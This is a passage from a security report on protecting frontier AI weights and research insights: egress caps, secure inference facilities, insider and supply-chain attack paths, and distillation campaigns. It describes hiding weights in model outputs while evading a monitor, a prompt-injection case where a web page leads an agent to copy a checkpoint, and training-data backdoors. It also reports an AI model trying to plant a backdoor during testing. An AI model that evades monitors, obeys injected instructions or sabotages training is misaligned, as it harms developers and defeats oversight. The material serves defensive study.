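The researchers tested the monitor on four models. It caught an attacker who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. When they turned the earlier scoring method into a simple alarm, it missed this attacker every time and gave a false alarm on honest traffic in every run. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch, because he could limit his changes to tokens where two candidates were nearly tied and honest machines often disagree. On two of the four models, the monitor almost never caught him within 250 answers.

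An attacker who hides this well can extract data only very slowly. The fastest rate that went entirely undetected was about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, with the fake users and 32-fold compression that Brown and colleagues assume, stealing their model through text would take about 60 years. But an attacker who had already copied the encrypted weights from a disk would need only the decryption key. A 256-bit key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, slightly more than one of those users receives in a day.

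Both tested attacks require the receiver to see the probabilities of the top candidate tokens, which Anthropic's public interface does not provide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect an attacker could still use the tokens alone, at a lower rate.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave. It said they were more specific to protecting model weights than most of its other security measures, which were established practice elsewhere. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker who had compromised much of its other security would still struggle to get the weights out undetected, which implies that they were not yet that low.

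The announcement does not give the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. In the accompanying report, Anthropic says that the project forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. At such an early stage, that may have been as useful as the cap. The company also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The security standard it was adopting did not cover state-sponsored attackers who specifically target Anthropic.

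Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls. The examples it lists include access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. Partners may well have such limits, but a cap on data leaving Anthropic's own systems cannot slow the theft of a partner's copy.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility where infrastructure could provide much more of the protection. The facility would only do inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The researchers intend it to meet SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale.

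The facility is divided into partitions. These can keep the model weights on different hardware from the software that reads customers' requests, and let only a few kinds of message pass between the two. In an ordinary server, both may be on the same machine, so a flaw in the software can expose the weights. With partitions, an attacker who takes over that software still has to get past the limits on messages to reach the weights.

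Some of these areas are connected by data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. No stolen password or software fault can reverse a diode. Remote logins and most downloads need two-way communication, so they cannot work over a single diode. But a service that answers questions needs a path in each direction, and an attacker who controlled the model's server could try to hide data in the outgoing answers. So even this facility would benefit from a cap on outgoing data and from replaying a sample of the answers.

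RAND also wants formal verification of the protocols that govern messages between partitions. This means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. A proof might establish that the component that passes on requests can never return anything from the memory that holds the weights. Such proofs are laborious, which is one reason to leave out every feature the facility doesn't need. They also cover only what is in the specification, so if the engineers forgot that a component's power use could reveal a key, the proof would not detect that flaw.

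Finally, the software has no update process. Once the facility was running, an attacker who had compromised a build server, as described earlier, would have no new release to corrupt. The disadvantage is that a flaw discovered later remains until someone takes the system out of service and replaces the software.

Comer and Young (2026) arrived at a similar design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps the facility had to perform, and removed every step they could. The result was a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking, few people present and tight restrictions on what could be brought in. Its service would be intermittent, and users would have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside".

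RAND says companies or governments could build its facility today with proven technology. In 2024, it thought nobody could yet build an SL5 system. Much of the difference probably comes from the facility's narrow purpose. RAND says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facility unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility is still a design, and the researchers recommend detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step.

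### What stays outside the boundary

A consumer chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could not run this way. Even for the uses RAND recommends, the protection covers only one copy of the model, and only from the day that copy arrives.

Other copies of the model are the most obvious gap. The developer normally keeps the original and its checkpoints, and other data centers may run the same model. Organizations also forget about stray copies, according to RAND's earlier study. Securing one copy does not make the others any safer, and a thief will take whichever is easiest to reach.

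The model also comes from a training environment that is probably less secure, because training needs large flows of data, frequent checkpoints and many engineers, all of which RAND's design excludes. Guarding the weights later achieves little if somebody has already stolen them from the training environment. If somebody has tampered with the training data, the secure facility will still run the altered model.

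An egress limit needs an exception because the developer sometimes has to move the weights. At 10 megabits per second, sending the example model to a second data center would take 18.5 days, so the developer will want a faster route for approved transfers. An attacker who can approve a transfer, or change the cap, can use that route at full speed. A monitor that looks for unusual traffic may miss the theft because it looks like a scheduled transfer. Anthropic's 2025 report lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's remaining work. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. This addresses the problem better than a lower cap would, but it is a control on the company's own staff.

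Formal verification and caps on outgoing data both make research harder. Researchers want to try new code every day, inspect what the model does internally and copy results to other machines. Any change to a formally verified component may invalidate its proof, and a cap low enough to protect the weights can delay legitimate work. If a developer moved its research elsewhere, it would have a second environment with the same weights and fewer restrictions.

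A cap on outbound bandwidth does little to stop small secrets from leaving. A 100-kilobyte document that explains a new training technique takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 10 megabits per second.

### When infrastructure could nearly suffice

Infrastructure could provide almost all of a model's protection if the model were frozen, with no retraining or software updates, if no usable copy existed outside the facility, and if nobody at the developer had any access to it after installation. An attacker would then gain nothing by stealing an employee's login. He would have to break into the building, find a flaw in the verified components, or hide the weights in the model's answers. A cap on output, with regular replays, could make that last method take decades.

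The model would still have to arrive free of tampering, and the people who designed and built the facility would have to be trustworthy. Authorized users could also misuse the model or use its answers for distillation.

The hardest condition to meet is that no copies of the model exist outside the data center. A government agency could buy a model, install it in a secure data center and forbid any changes, but the developer would normally keep the original to sell to others and to build on. The arrangement would protect the agency's questions and answers and give it some assurance that nobody had altered the model after delivery. However, the secrecy of the weights would still depend on the developer unless it deleted every other copy, including checkpoints close to the final version, and somebody confirmed the deletion.

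A frozen model also does not stay at the frontier for long. The developer's most valuable weights are usually those it is still training or has just finished training, and its employees and AI agents work on them every day.

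## Ways into the cluster through the developer's accounts, software and AI agents

Employees and AI agents reach the weights through accounts, and an attacker who takes over the right account can reach the weights too. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* acknowledges that researchers cannot train a model unless its weights are on research infrastructure, which makes the credentials for that infrastructure a target. Work on data center security often does not cover this risk. IAPS, for example, excludes decisions made when developing or deploying models from its definition of data center security. That is a sensible way to limit a study, but attackers can still exploit weaknesses that those decisions create.

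### Why a stolen login looks legitimate

When an engineer signs in, the developer's identity system checks her password and usually a second factor, such as a code on her phone. It then issues a session token, a short piece of signed data that her computer attaches to every later request so that she doesn't have to sign in again. The data center confirms that the token is genuine and current, then carries out any request her account is allowed to make.

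Checking an employee's password and phone at sign-in does not establish who uses the account afterward. In many systems, the token issued at sign-in works for anyone who holds it, so an attacker who copies it needs neither the password nor the phone. The operator can require requests to come from a registered laptop, which stops an attacker from using a copied token on another machine but does not help if the attacker controls the laptop.

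The data center cannot check why someone wants a file, because a researcher copying a model checkpoint to run an experiment sends the same request as a thief copying it to sell.

Valid credentials are plentiful. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that a single campaign took more than 50,000 secrets, tokens and keys. Few of them would give access to anything important at a frontier developer, but their number suggests that this kind of theft has become routine.

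### From a researcher's laptop to a checkpoint

Stealing weights this way would normally take several steps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real attack campaigns usually chain methods from different categories. One plausible path looks like this:

| Stage | What the attacker gains | What the data center operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over a researcher's laptop or session | Her messages, code and open logins | Nothing, because the laptop is the developer's |
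| Searches the developer's internal tools | Where checkpoints are, who can read them, and perhaps credentials that colleagues left in code or messages | Nothing, unless those tools run in the data center |
| Reaches an account that may read checkpoints | Permission to open the weights | A normal login by an approved account |
| Requests an approved transfer | A copy in a less protected place | A large transfer to a permitted destination |
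| Copies the weights from there | The weights | Nothing, if the destination is outside its network |

The operator has nothing to examine until the third stage, and by then the attacker is using an account that the developer approved for the purpose. The operator's best chance to notice the attacker is during the transfer. Guo and Tomlinson say that monitoring and logging are essential on the machines that transfer data in and out, and that some high-security sites can also limit transfer speeds. Without such a limit, a machine sending 100 gigabits per second would move the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example in under three minutes.

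The attacker could fail at any stage. The researcher may have no connection to anyone who can read checkpoints, or the only permitted destinations may be as well guarded as the source. But the developer decides whether either obstacle exists.

### Identity systems, administrators and support staff

A researcher's account gives her access to whatever her projects require. An administrator of the identity system can get access to much more, because he can create accounts, change permissions and replace other people's second factors. An intruder with his login could give an obscure account permission to read checkpoints, then use it. The operator would see a valid login with valid permissions. Unless the developer told it, the operator could not know that the permission had been granted an hour earlier and served no project.

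Support staff rarely have access to the weights, but they can restore access for people who do. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, warn that attackers can exploit help desk employees to reset passwords for key accounts, or hijack the phone numbers used for second factors. They also mention malicious browser plug-ins that steal source code from a software developer's machine. These attacks happen at the developer or its phone company, and the data center operator sees only the successful login that follows.

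The operator can restrict and monitor its own administrators. But when a frontier developer rents whole machines and gives the operator little access, the developer's administrators have more power than the operator's. Only the developer can decide how its help desk verifies callers, how long sessions last, and how quickly former employees lose access.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated three of these methods as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because they exploit lapses by the defender: exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and compromised software packages. These ratings were for stealing algorithmic insights. Stealing weights usually takes more steps, so an amateur who got into a researcher's account might well get no further.

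### The build pipeline and borrowed code

The build server in the earlier example corrupted the software inside an enclave. Much of the code a developer runs on its cluster lacks an enclave's protection and probably gets less scrutiny. Training programs need to read and write checkpoints, and testing tools need to load them. An attacker who alters one of these programs may never have to log in to the data center, because the developer's normal release process will deliver the altered code and run it with the permissions the attacker needs.

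An attacker may also be able to get in through open-source packages, without breaking into the developer's own code. AI software depends on these packages, and many of them depend on others maintained by people the developer has never met. Someone who gains control of a package can publish an update that runs on the laptops, build servers and training machines of everyone who installs it.

One such attack can supply the credentials for another. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used a key that nobody had revoked to steal tokens for a code repository, which then led to a malicious release of an AI software package that collected its users' credentials.

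The data center operator sees an approved account submit a job containing properly signed software. It can scan for packages already known to be malicious and block connections to unexpected addresses, but it cannot easily judge new code. Research code changes constantly, and a program that reads every layer of a model and writes out a compressed version could be an efficiency experiment or a theft. The developer chooses which outside packages to admit, who may approve a change, and which secrets its build machines hold.

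### Bribed, coerced and planted insiders

Sometimes the person using an employee's account is that employee. RAND lists bribery, extortion and candidate placement (getting one's own agent hired) among the ways to obtain weights through people, along with pressure on the organization as a whole and access that the organization has formally approved. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many of the more exotic attacks but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

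An insider skips most of the steps in the table. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes that people with legitimate access can steal weights or poison training data without the elaborate intrusions that outsiders have to attempt. An insider also knows which transfers are routine and which questions colleagues will ask.

Candidate placement now extends beyond traditional espionage. Gekker and colleagues report that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps company laptops running in the United States while the operative controls them from abroad. These laptops would pass a check for a registered device and an American address. Gekker and colleagues think the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are insufficient against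 such threats.

Senior insiders are harder to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They may also influence the people who would investigate them. An outside operator is less exposed to that influence, which is an advantage of renting, but it would still need a reason to question an instruction from its customer's chief executive.

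Developers do not claim to have solved the insider problem. In a version of its policy quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" under the security standard then called ASL-3, but excluded sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state. RAND similarly classes ordinary insiders as OC3, but a state that recruits one can bring OC4 or OC5 resources to the operation.

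### Suppliers with access

A developer also gives access to outside companies besides its data center operator. One may manage the developer's laptops, with the ability to install software on all of them. Another may provide the login service, and contractors may have accounts for testing models or preparing data. An attacker who breaks into one of these companies gains whatever access the developer granted it. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that attackers have been collecting access tokens for AI services in this way.

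The operator can vet its own hardware makers and maintenance firms, but it has no contract with the developer's suppliers and may not know who they are. If one of those suppliers signs in, the operator sees an account that its customer has approved. So the developer has to decide whether a supplier needs access, and notice when the supplier has lost control of that access.

### AI agents that hold credentials

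Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders. Agents are in some ways more exposed than employees. A coding agent may need credentials for the code repository, the job scheduler and the storage system, and it may use them at any hour and much faster than a person could. An operator that looks for logins at 3 a.m. or thousands of file requests in a minute will see its customer's agents do both every day.

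An attacker can steal an AI agent's credentials, just as with an employee's, or use prompt injection to influence what the agent does with them. Agents read bug reports, web pages and the documentation of outside packages, and an attacker can put instructions in that text. The agent may follow them because language models do not reliably distinguish the material they are working on from the instructions they are supposed to follow. Guo and Tomlinson consider these models particularly vulnerable because they usually have to handle untrusted input, and adequate access control is difficult to apply to them.

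Suppose a developer asks an agent to investigate a failed training run. The agent has permission to read the logs, open the checkpoint and start new jobs. It looks up an error message and finds a page where an attacker has listed copying the checkpoint to another storage location as a step in the repair. If the agent complies, the data center receives a request from the right account, on the right machine, during an assigned task. The checkpoint has not yet been stolen, and even the developer's own staff might take the copy for a sensible precaution.

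An agent might also act against its developer's wishes without an outside attacker. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations using AI in high-stakes settings should treat the models as potential insider risks. Their memo is about government agencies and contractors, where models have privileged access to sensitive networks and information. The argument seems to apply at least as well to a frontier developer, whose agents may work on the code and training of their own successors.

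It is uncertain how likely a model is to tamper with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the ability, though they expected that to change soon. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a different kind of attempted sabotage, in which an Anthropic model spent 34 hours during testing trying to plant a backdoor in an open-source project.

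Agents that work as intended can still weaken the developer's internal access controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code could show an employee information they aren't authorized to see. Someone who took over that employee's session could then ask the assistant for that information instead of looking for an account with more access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that internal models amplify traditional insider threats.

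The operator can isolate the machines that run agents and restrict where those machines connect, but the developer decides what an agent may read, which credentials it holds, and which actions need a person's approval. If the developer gives an agent access to checkpoints and an approved way to move them, the agent is already inside the boundary the data center is supposed to defend.

### Sabotage through the same routes

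A cap on outgoing traffic can hinder a thief, who has to read the weights and get them out of the cluster. It does not stop a saboteur, who sends data into the cluster to change something there and doesn't need to move terabytes.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish attacks that make a model perform worse from attacks that give it hidden behavior serving the attacker. The hidden behavior might be a backdoor, which stays inactive until a trigger appears. For example, a coding model could write secure software in every test but insert subtle flaws when it recognizes a government project. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about "secret loyalties", where a more capable future model would pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative.

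Training data is one way in for an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In their hypothetical example of a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker would need to supply about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029 percent of the training data, if a filter removed 99.9 percent of the poisoned text. This assumes that the number of documents needed stays the same for a model hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments, which may not hold. Still, the amounts are so small that inspecting samples of the data would probably miss the poisoned text.

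A stolen account can help an attacker poison a model's training data even if the account has no permission to change anything. Anyone can publish text online and hope that a developer collects it, but an outsider does not know what will survive the developer's filters. In a fictional scenario from *AI Integrity*, Chinese operatives obtain the credentials of several engineers who work on the first and largest stage of training. They use the credentials to study the company's data filters, then publish poisoned code that will pass them. The company collects the code and trains on it. Because the data center never receives a malicious command, its operator has nothing to detect.

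Other attacks need more access. After the first stage of training, developers use smaller, mostly private datasets to shape a model's behavior, so tampering with this data usually requires an insider or an insider's account. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check it less carefully than text from the internet. They also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model failed to remove the attack's poisoned examples even after researchers gave it an exact description of how the attack worked.

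Random changes to a model's weights are relatively easy to notice because the model suddenly performs worse than its saved checkpoints and past records would predict. A more careful attacker could train a poisoned version elsewhere and substitute it for the real file. For a finished model, the operator can help detect the substitution by comparing the hash of the weights it serves with one the developer approved. This works only if the developer recorded the right hash and the attacker cannot replace it. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed reference to compare them with.

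An attacker can also alter the code that trains or tests the model, perhaps so that a safety test always passes. The data center operator sees what looks like a routine software change by an approved engineer. The operator can keep logs that the engineer cannot erase, which would help investigators later, but it does not know what the code was supposed to do.

### How the risks of separate routes combine

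Suppose an attacker tries to steal a model both through the data center and through the developer's own systems. Call his chance of success through the data center d and his chance through the developer r. He fails only if both attempts fail. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is (1 − d)(1 − r), so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r)

The following numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

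| Chance through the data center (d) | Chance through the developer (r) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 58% |
| 1% | 40% | 41% |
| 30% | 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% |

Cutting the data center's risk from 30 percent to 1 percent is a major achievement, but it lowers the total risk by only 17 percentage points, because the attacker still gets in through the developer in 40 percent of the cases where the data center stops him. The total cannot fall below r, however good the data center becomes. Likewise, a developer with excellent internal security would still face a 31 percent risk if it used the weaker data center.

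An r of 40 percent can come from several small weaknesses rather than one glaring one. An attacker who tried six independent routes, each with an 8 percent chance of success, would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding through at least one. Closing one route completely would reduce that to 34 percent.

Neither chance is likely to be close to zero for real attackers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report which concluded that neither existing data centers nor AI companies could prevent a capable state from stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that distinct attack vectors "can independently lead to compromise", meaning that one route can be enough by itself. This is different from the statistical independence that the calculation assumes.

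Many attackers would not try every route. An attacker who could tell which route was easier might try only that one, and his chance of success would then be the larger of d and r. In the example, that chance would be 40 percent both before and after the data center improved, so the investment would not reduce it. An attacker who had planned to divide his resources might also respond to a stronger data center by using all of them against the developer. If that raised r to 50 percent, his total chance of success would be about 50 percent instead of 41.

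The outcomes are probably correlated too. A state agency that is good at attacking data centers is likely to be good at attacking companies, and a developer that neglects its own security may also choose a careless operator. The original total would be 40 percent instead of 58 if every attacker who could get through the data center could also get through the developer, and 70 percent if no attacker could get through both. Once d is 1 percent, the total is between 40 and 41 percent whatever the correlation. So after a large improvement to the data center, the developer's weaknesses account for most of the remaining risk even if the outcomes are not independent, provided r stays the same.

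### Whether the operator could detect the misuse

A good operator might argue that it lowers r as well as d. It sees every login to the data center and every large transfer, and it can notice when an account that normally reads small files opens an entire checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this kind of monitoring, including of how users access models and how programs communicate. An outside operator can also keep its records where an intruder with the developer's passwords cannot delete them.

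This objection is partly right. If the operator stopped half of the thefts that would otherwise succeed through the developer, r would fall from 40 to 20 percent, and the total with the improved data center would fall from 41 to about 21 percent. That is a larger drop in the total than the one from reducing d from 30 percent to 1 percent.

Theft is hard to distinguish from legitimate activity. If a developer's staff and agents make 10,000 legitimate large reads of checkpoints a day, for experiments, tests and restarts after hardware failures, an alarm that wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce ten false alarms a day. That is about 3,650 a year, compared with perhaps one real theft. A security team could investigate ten alarms a day, but to settle each one it would have to find out whether the researcher was supposed to be using that checkpoint for that project, and only the developer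 knows. If the data center operator asks by messaging the researcher's account, an attacker who controls the account may reply.

The operator would also have to act quickly. A three-minute transfer will be over before anyone can respond to an alarm, so the operator would need to block suspicious transfers before investigating them. It could do this only if the developer accepted delays to legitimate work and did not let its own administrators bypass the block.

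Operators often see less than the objection assumes, because the restricted access and enclaves that protect a developer from a dishonest operator also limit what an honest operator can monitor. Early warning signs are more likely to appear on the developer's side, where the attacker first takes over an account. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes a recent case in which the AI company Perplexity itself blocked an agent seeking credentials to the company's cloud account.

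A patient attacker can also behave normally for a long time. RAND wrote in 2024 that most intrusions by advanced groups such as state agencies go undiscovered for years. An operator is most likely to catch an intruder rushing to remove terabytes of weights, and much less likely to catch one who changes a few lines of training code or reads the developer's research documents on a laptop that never connects to the data center.

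## Research secrets and model outputs that leak without the weights

Research documents like these may be worth more than the weights to a rival with its own chips and engineers. Even if a developer locked up every copy of its weights, its knowledge of how to build models could still leak, and rivals could copy some of a model's abilities from the answers it sells to customers.

### What an insight is and why its size matters

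In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted three kinds of technique as algorithmic insights. Some improve training, such as a better architecture or a new way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. The rest make a finished model faster, more accurate or cheaper to run. The researchers left out weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

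These techniques partly substitute for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain per year. On that trend, a rival one year behind would gain about as much from stealing all the techniques it lacked as from tripling its chips.

A single training recipe may be recorded in code, slides for executives, drafts of conference papers and abandoned experiments, and remembered by the people who built it. A thief needs only one of these sources, and each requires a different kind of protection.

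The size of model weights slows a thief down, but many research insights are too small to have that protection. Participants in the RAND study said that the attention mechanism, a core part of the transformer architecture behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Other insights are large, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

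Research secrets can leak through channels that are too slow for stealing weights. A thief can photograph a whiteboard through a window. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of chips, vibrating in response to the sound. Some insights also leak through the product itself. Outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its answers and speed. Once reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were on sale, others could easily notice and copy the idea.

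### How experts rated the attacks

The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately in writing. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each of the five attacker capacities, and the researchers combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5.

The resulting list has 44 attack vectors in nine categories. It keeps the 38 vectors from RAND's study of weights and adds six:

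- recruiting or questioning former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later collects or leaks secrets

The experts rated weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible to exploit for attackers of every capacity. They thought even an amateur could exploit a misconfigured system or a former employee. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern, and much of their worry was about ordinary indiscretion. Securing a data center does not stop an employee from giving away an insight over dinner at a conference.

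These ratings are the judgments of a small group, not counts of real thefts. Only one participant had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the group probably judged attacks better than it judged how much the countermeasures would slow researchers down.

### The five levels and the case for compartments

The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop attackers at the capacity level with the same number. Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and a developer needs them in addition to suitable protection for its weights. The table lists some of what each level adds.

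| Level | Examples of new measures | How the developer divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private internal test versions of AI models; intrusion detection | No new rules |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff; limits on using insights as training data | Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; screening of new hires; monitoring for unusual behavior; no personal devices for AI research | Named compartments with lists of authorized people, and monitoring of what passes between them |
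| ISL4 | Shielded and soundproofed rooms; strict travel rules; remote work only from approved places | Encryption and the operating system separate compartments, even from privileged users |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances; no remote work on insights; on-site living quarters | Nobody works in more than one top compartment, and different compartments use different suppliers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most developers of proprietary AI already meet the first two levels or should want to, because the measures cost little. The third level, ISL3, resembles what security-conscious defense contractors do. The last two levels would change how a company works, could take years to prepare, and might require government help.

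Compartmentalization means dividing knowledge so that no single person, account or device holds all of it. It is the central principle because people have to know a developer's insights to use them, so the developer cannot lock them away as it can weights. Since somebody will probably leak something, the developer has to limit how much each leak reveals.

Suppose 200 researchers all know every secret, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking what they know. If the leaks are independent, the chance that everything gets out in a given year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If the secrets are instead divided equally among ten compartments of 20 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is still 87 percent, but each compartment has only an 18 percent chance of leaking. The expected loss therefore falls from 87 to 18 percent of the secrets.

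These numbers are invented, and the real benefit would be smaller because senior researchers would know several compartments and one compartment might hold most of the value. Researchers also often need to combine ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase, like the one described earlier, would undo much of the separation.

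### Stolen weights compared with stolen insights

Someone who steals weights needs hardware but no research team, and can use or modify the model at once. The stolen model becomes outdated as developers release better ones.

To use a stolen insight, a thief needs the chips, data and skilled engineers to build a model with it, but the insight can then improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that obtained the core techniques of RLHF before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every later language model it trained much more usable.

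A criminal group would normally want the weights, while a well-funded AI company might prefer the research insights. But a thief who cannot use an insight can still sell it to someone who can.

Good techniques can greatly reduce the computing power needed to train an AI model, but developing one still takes substantial resources. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models rivaled leading American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing power, partly because of new algorithms. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but that excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

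### How distillation works

A company that lacks a rival's weights and insights can still learn from its model's answers. Distillation is a normal way to make small models from large ones. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in training that year's frontier models. Developers object when a competitor does it to their models without permission, which typically involves these steps:

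1. The competitor gets access to the stronger model, called the teacher. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so the labs it has accused mostly went through resellers that open accounts with false identities or use stolen payment cards and keys.
2. It sends prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as writing software, or replays conversations from its own customers.
3. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
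4. It removes poor examples, sometimes by having the teacher grade them.
5. It trains its own model, the student, to assign a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote.

Distillation does not reproduce the teacher model's weights. Researchers have used ordinary access to some OpenAI models to work out one component of their weights, but experts disagree about how far this approach could go.

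Reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Developers therefore often hide it or show only a summary.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had sent Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

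In June, Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) described a letter in which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba another 28.8 million exchanges (each one request and its answer) made between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers part of the same period, so the two figures for Alibaba overlap.

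| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
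| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up its own reselling service through a shell company to collect such transcripts.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each student model learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as its own model's. Forwarding the requests also sent those customers' private data to an American company. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it does not say how large they were.

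That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint US advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named six companies and listed OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as targets alongside Claude. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some details are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or the dates may be wrong.

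China's commerce ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, cites the AI expert Tian Feng, who called the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common, but its complaint is about false accounts and lack of permission, which Tian's point does not rebut.

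A better objection is that the Chinese models may owe less to American ones than the disclosures suggest. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best models with public weights are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a good open model need not have been trained on outputs from Claude or GPT. The disclosures are fairly strong evidence that companies wanted Claude's answers in huge quantities, but much weaker evidence that they needed them.

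### Reasoning that customers can reuse

A model may need its hidden reasoning again later in the conversation, so Anthropic gives the customer's software a reference to that reasoning, which the software sends back with the next request. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to reuse these references in new sessions and get Claude to reveal the full text.

OpenAI had a related problem. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that the security company Xint had found a flaw in compaction, the process that shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. In both cases the weakness was in the design of the developer's service, so a stronger enclave or a better-guarded building would not have removed it.

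### Why the controls belong to the developer

A data center's defences are meant to stop data that should not leave, but a distiller collects answers that the service is supposed to send. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes of text, the whole campaign would total roughly 600 gigabytes over three months, an average of 0.6 megabits per second. Even answers ten times as long would fit under the 10-megabit cap in the earlier example, though other customers would also need that capacity.

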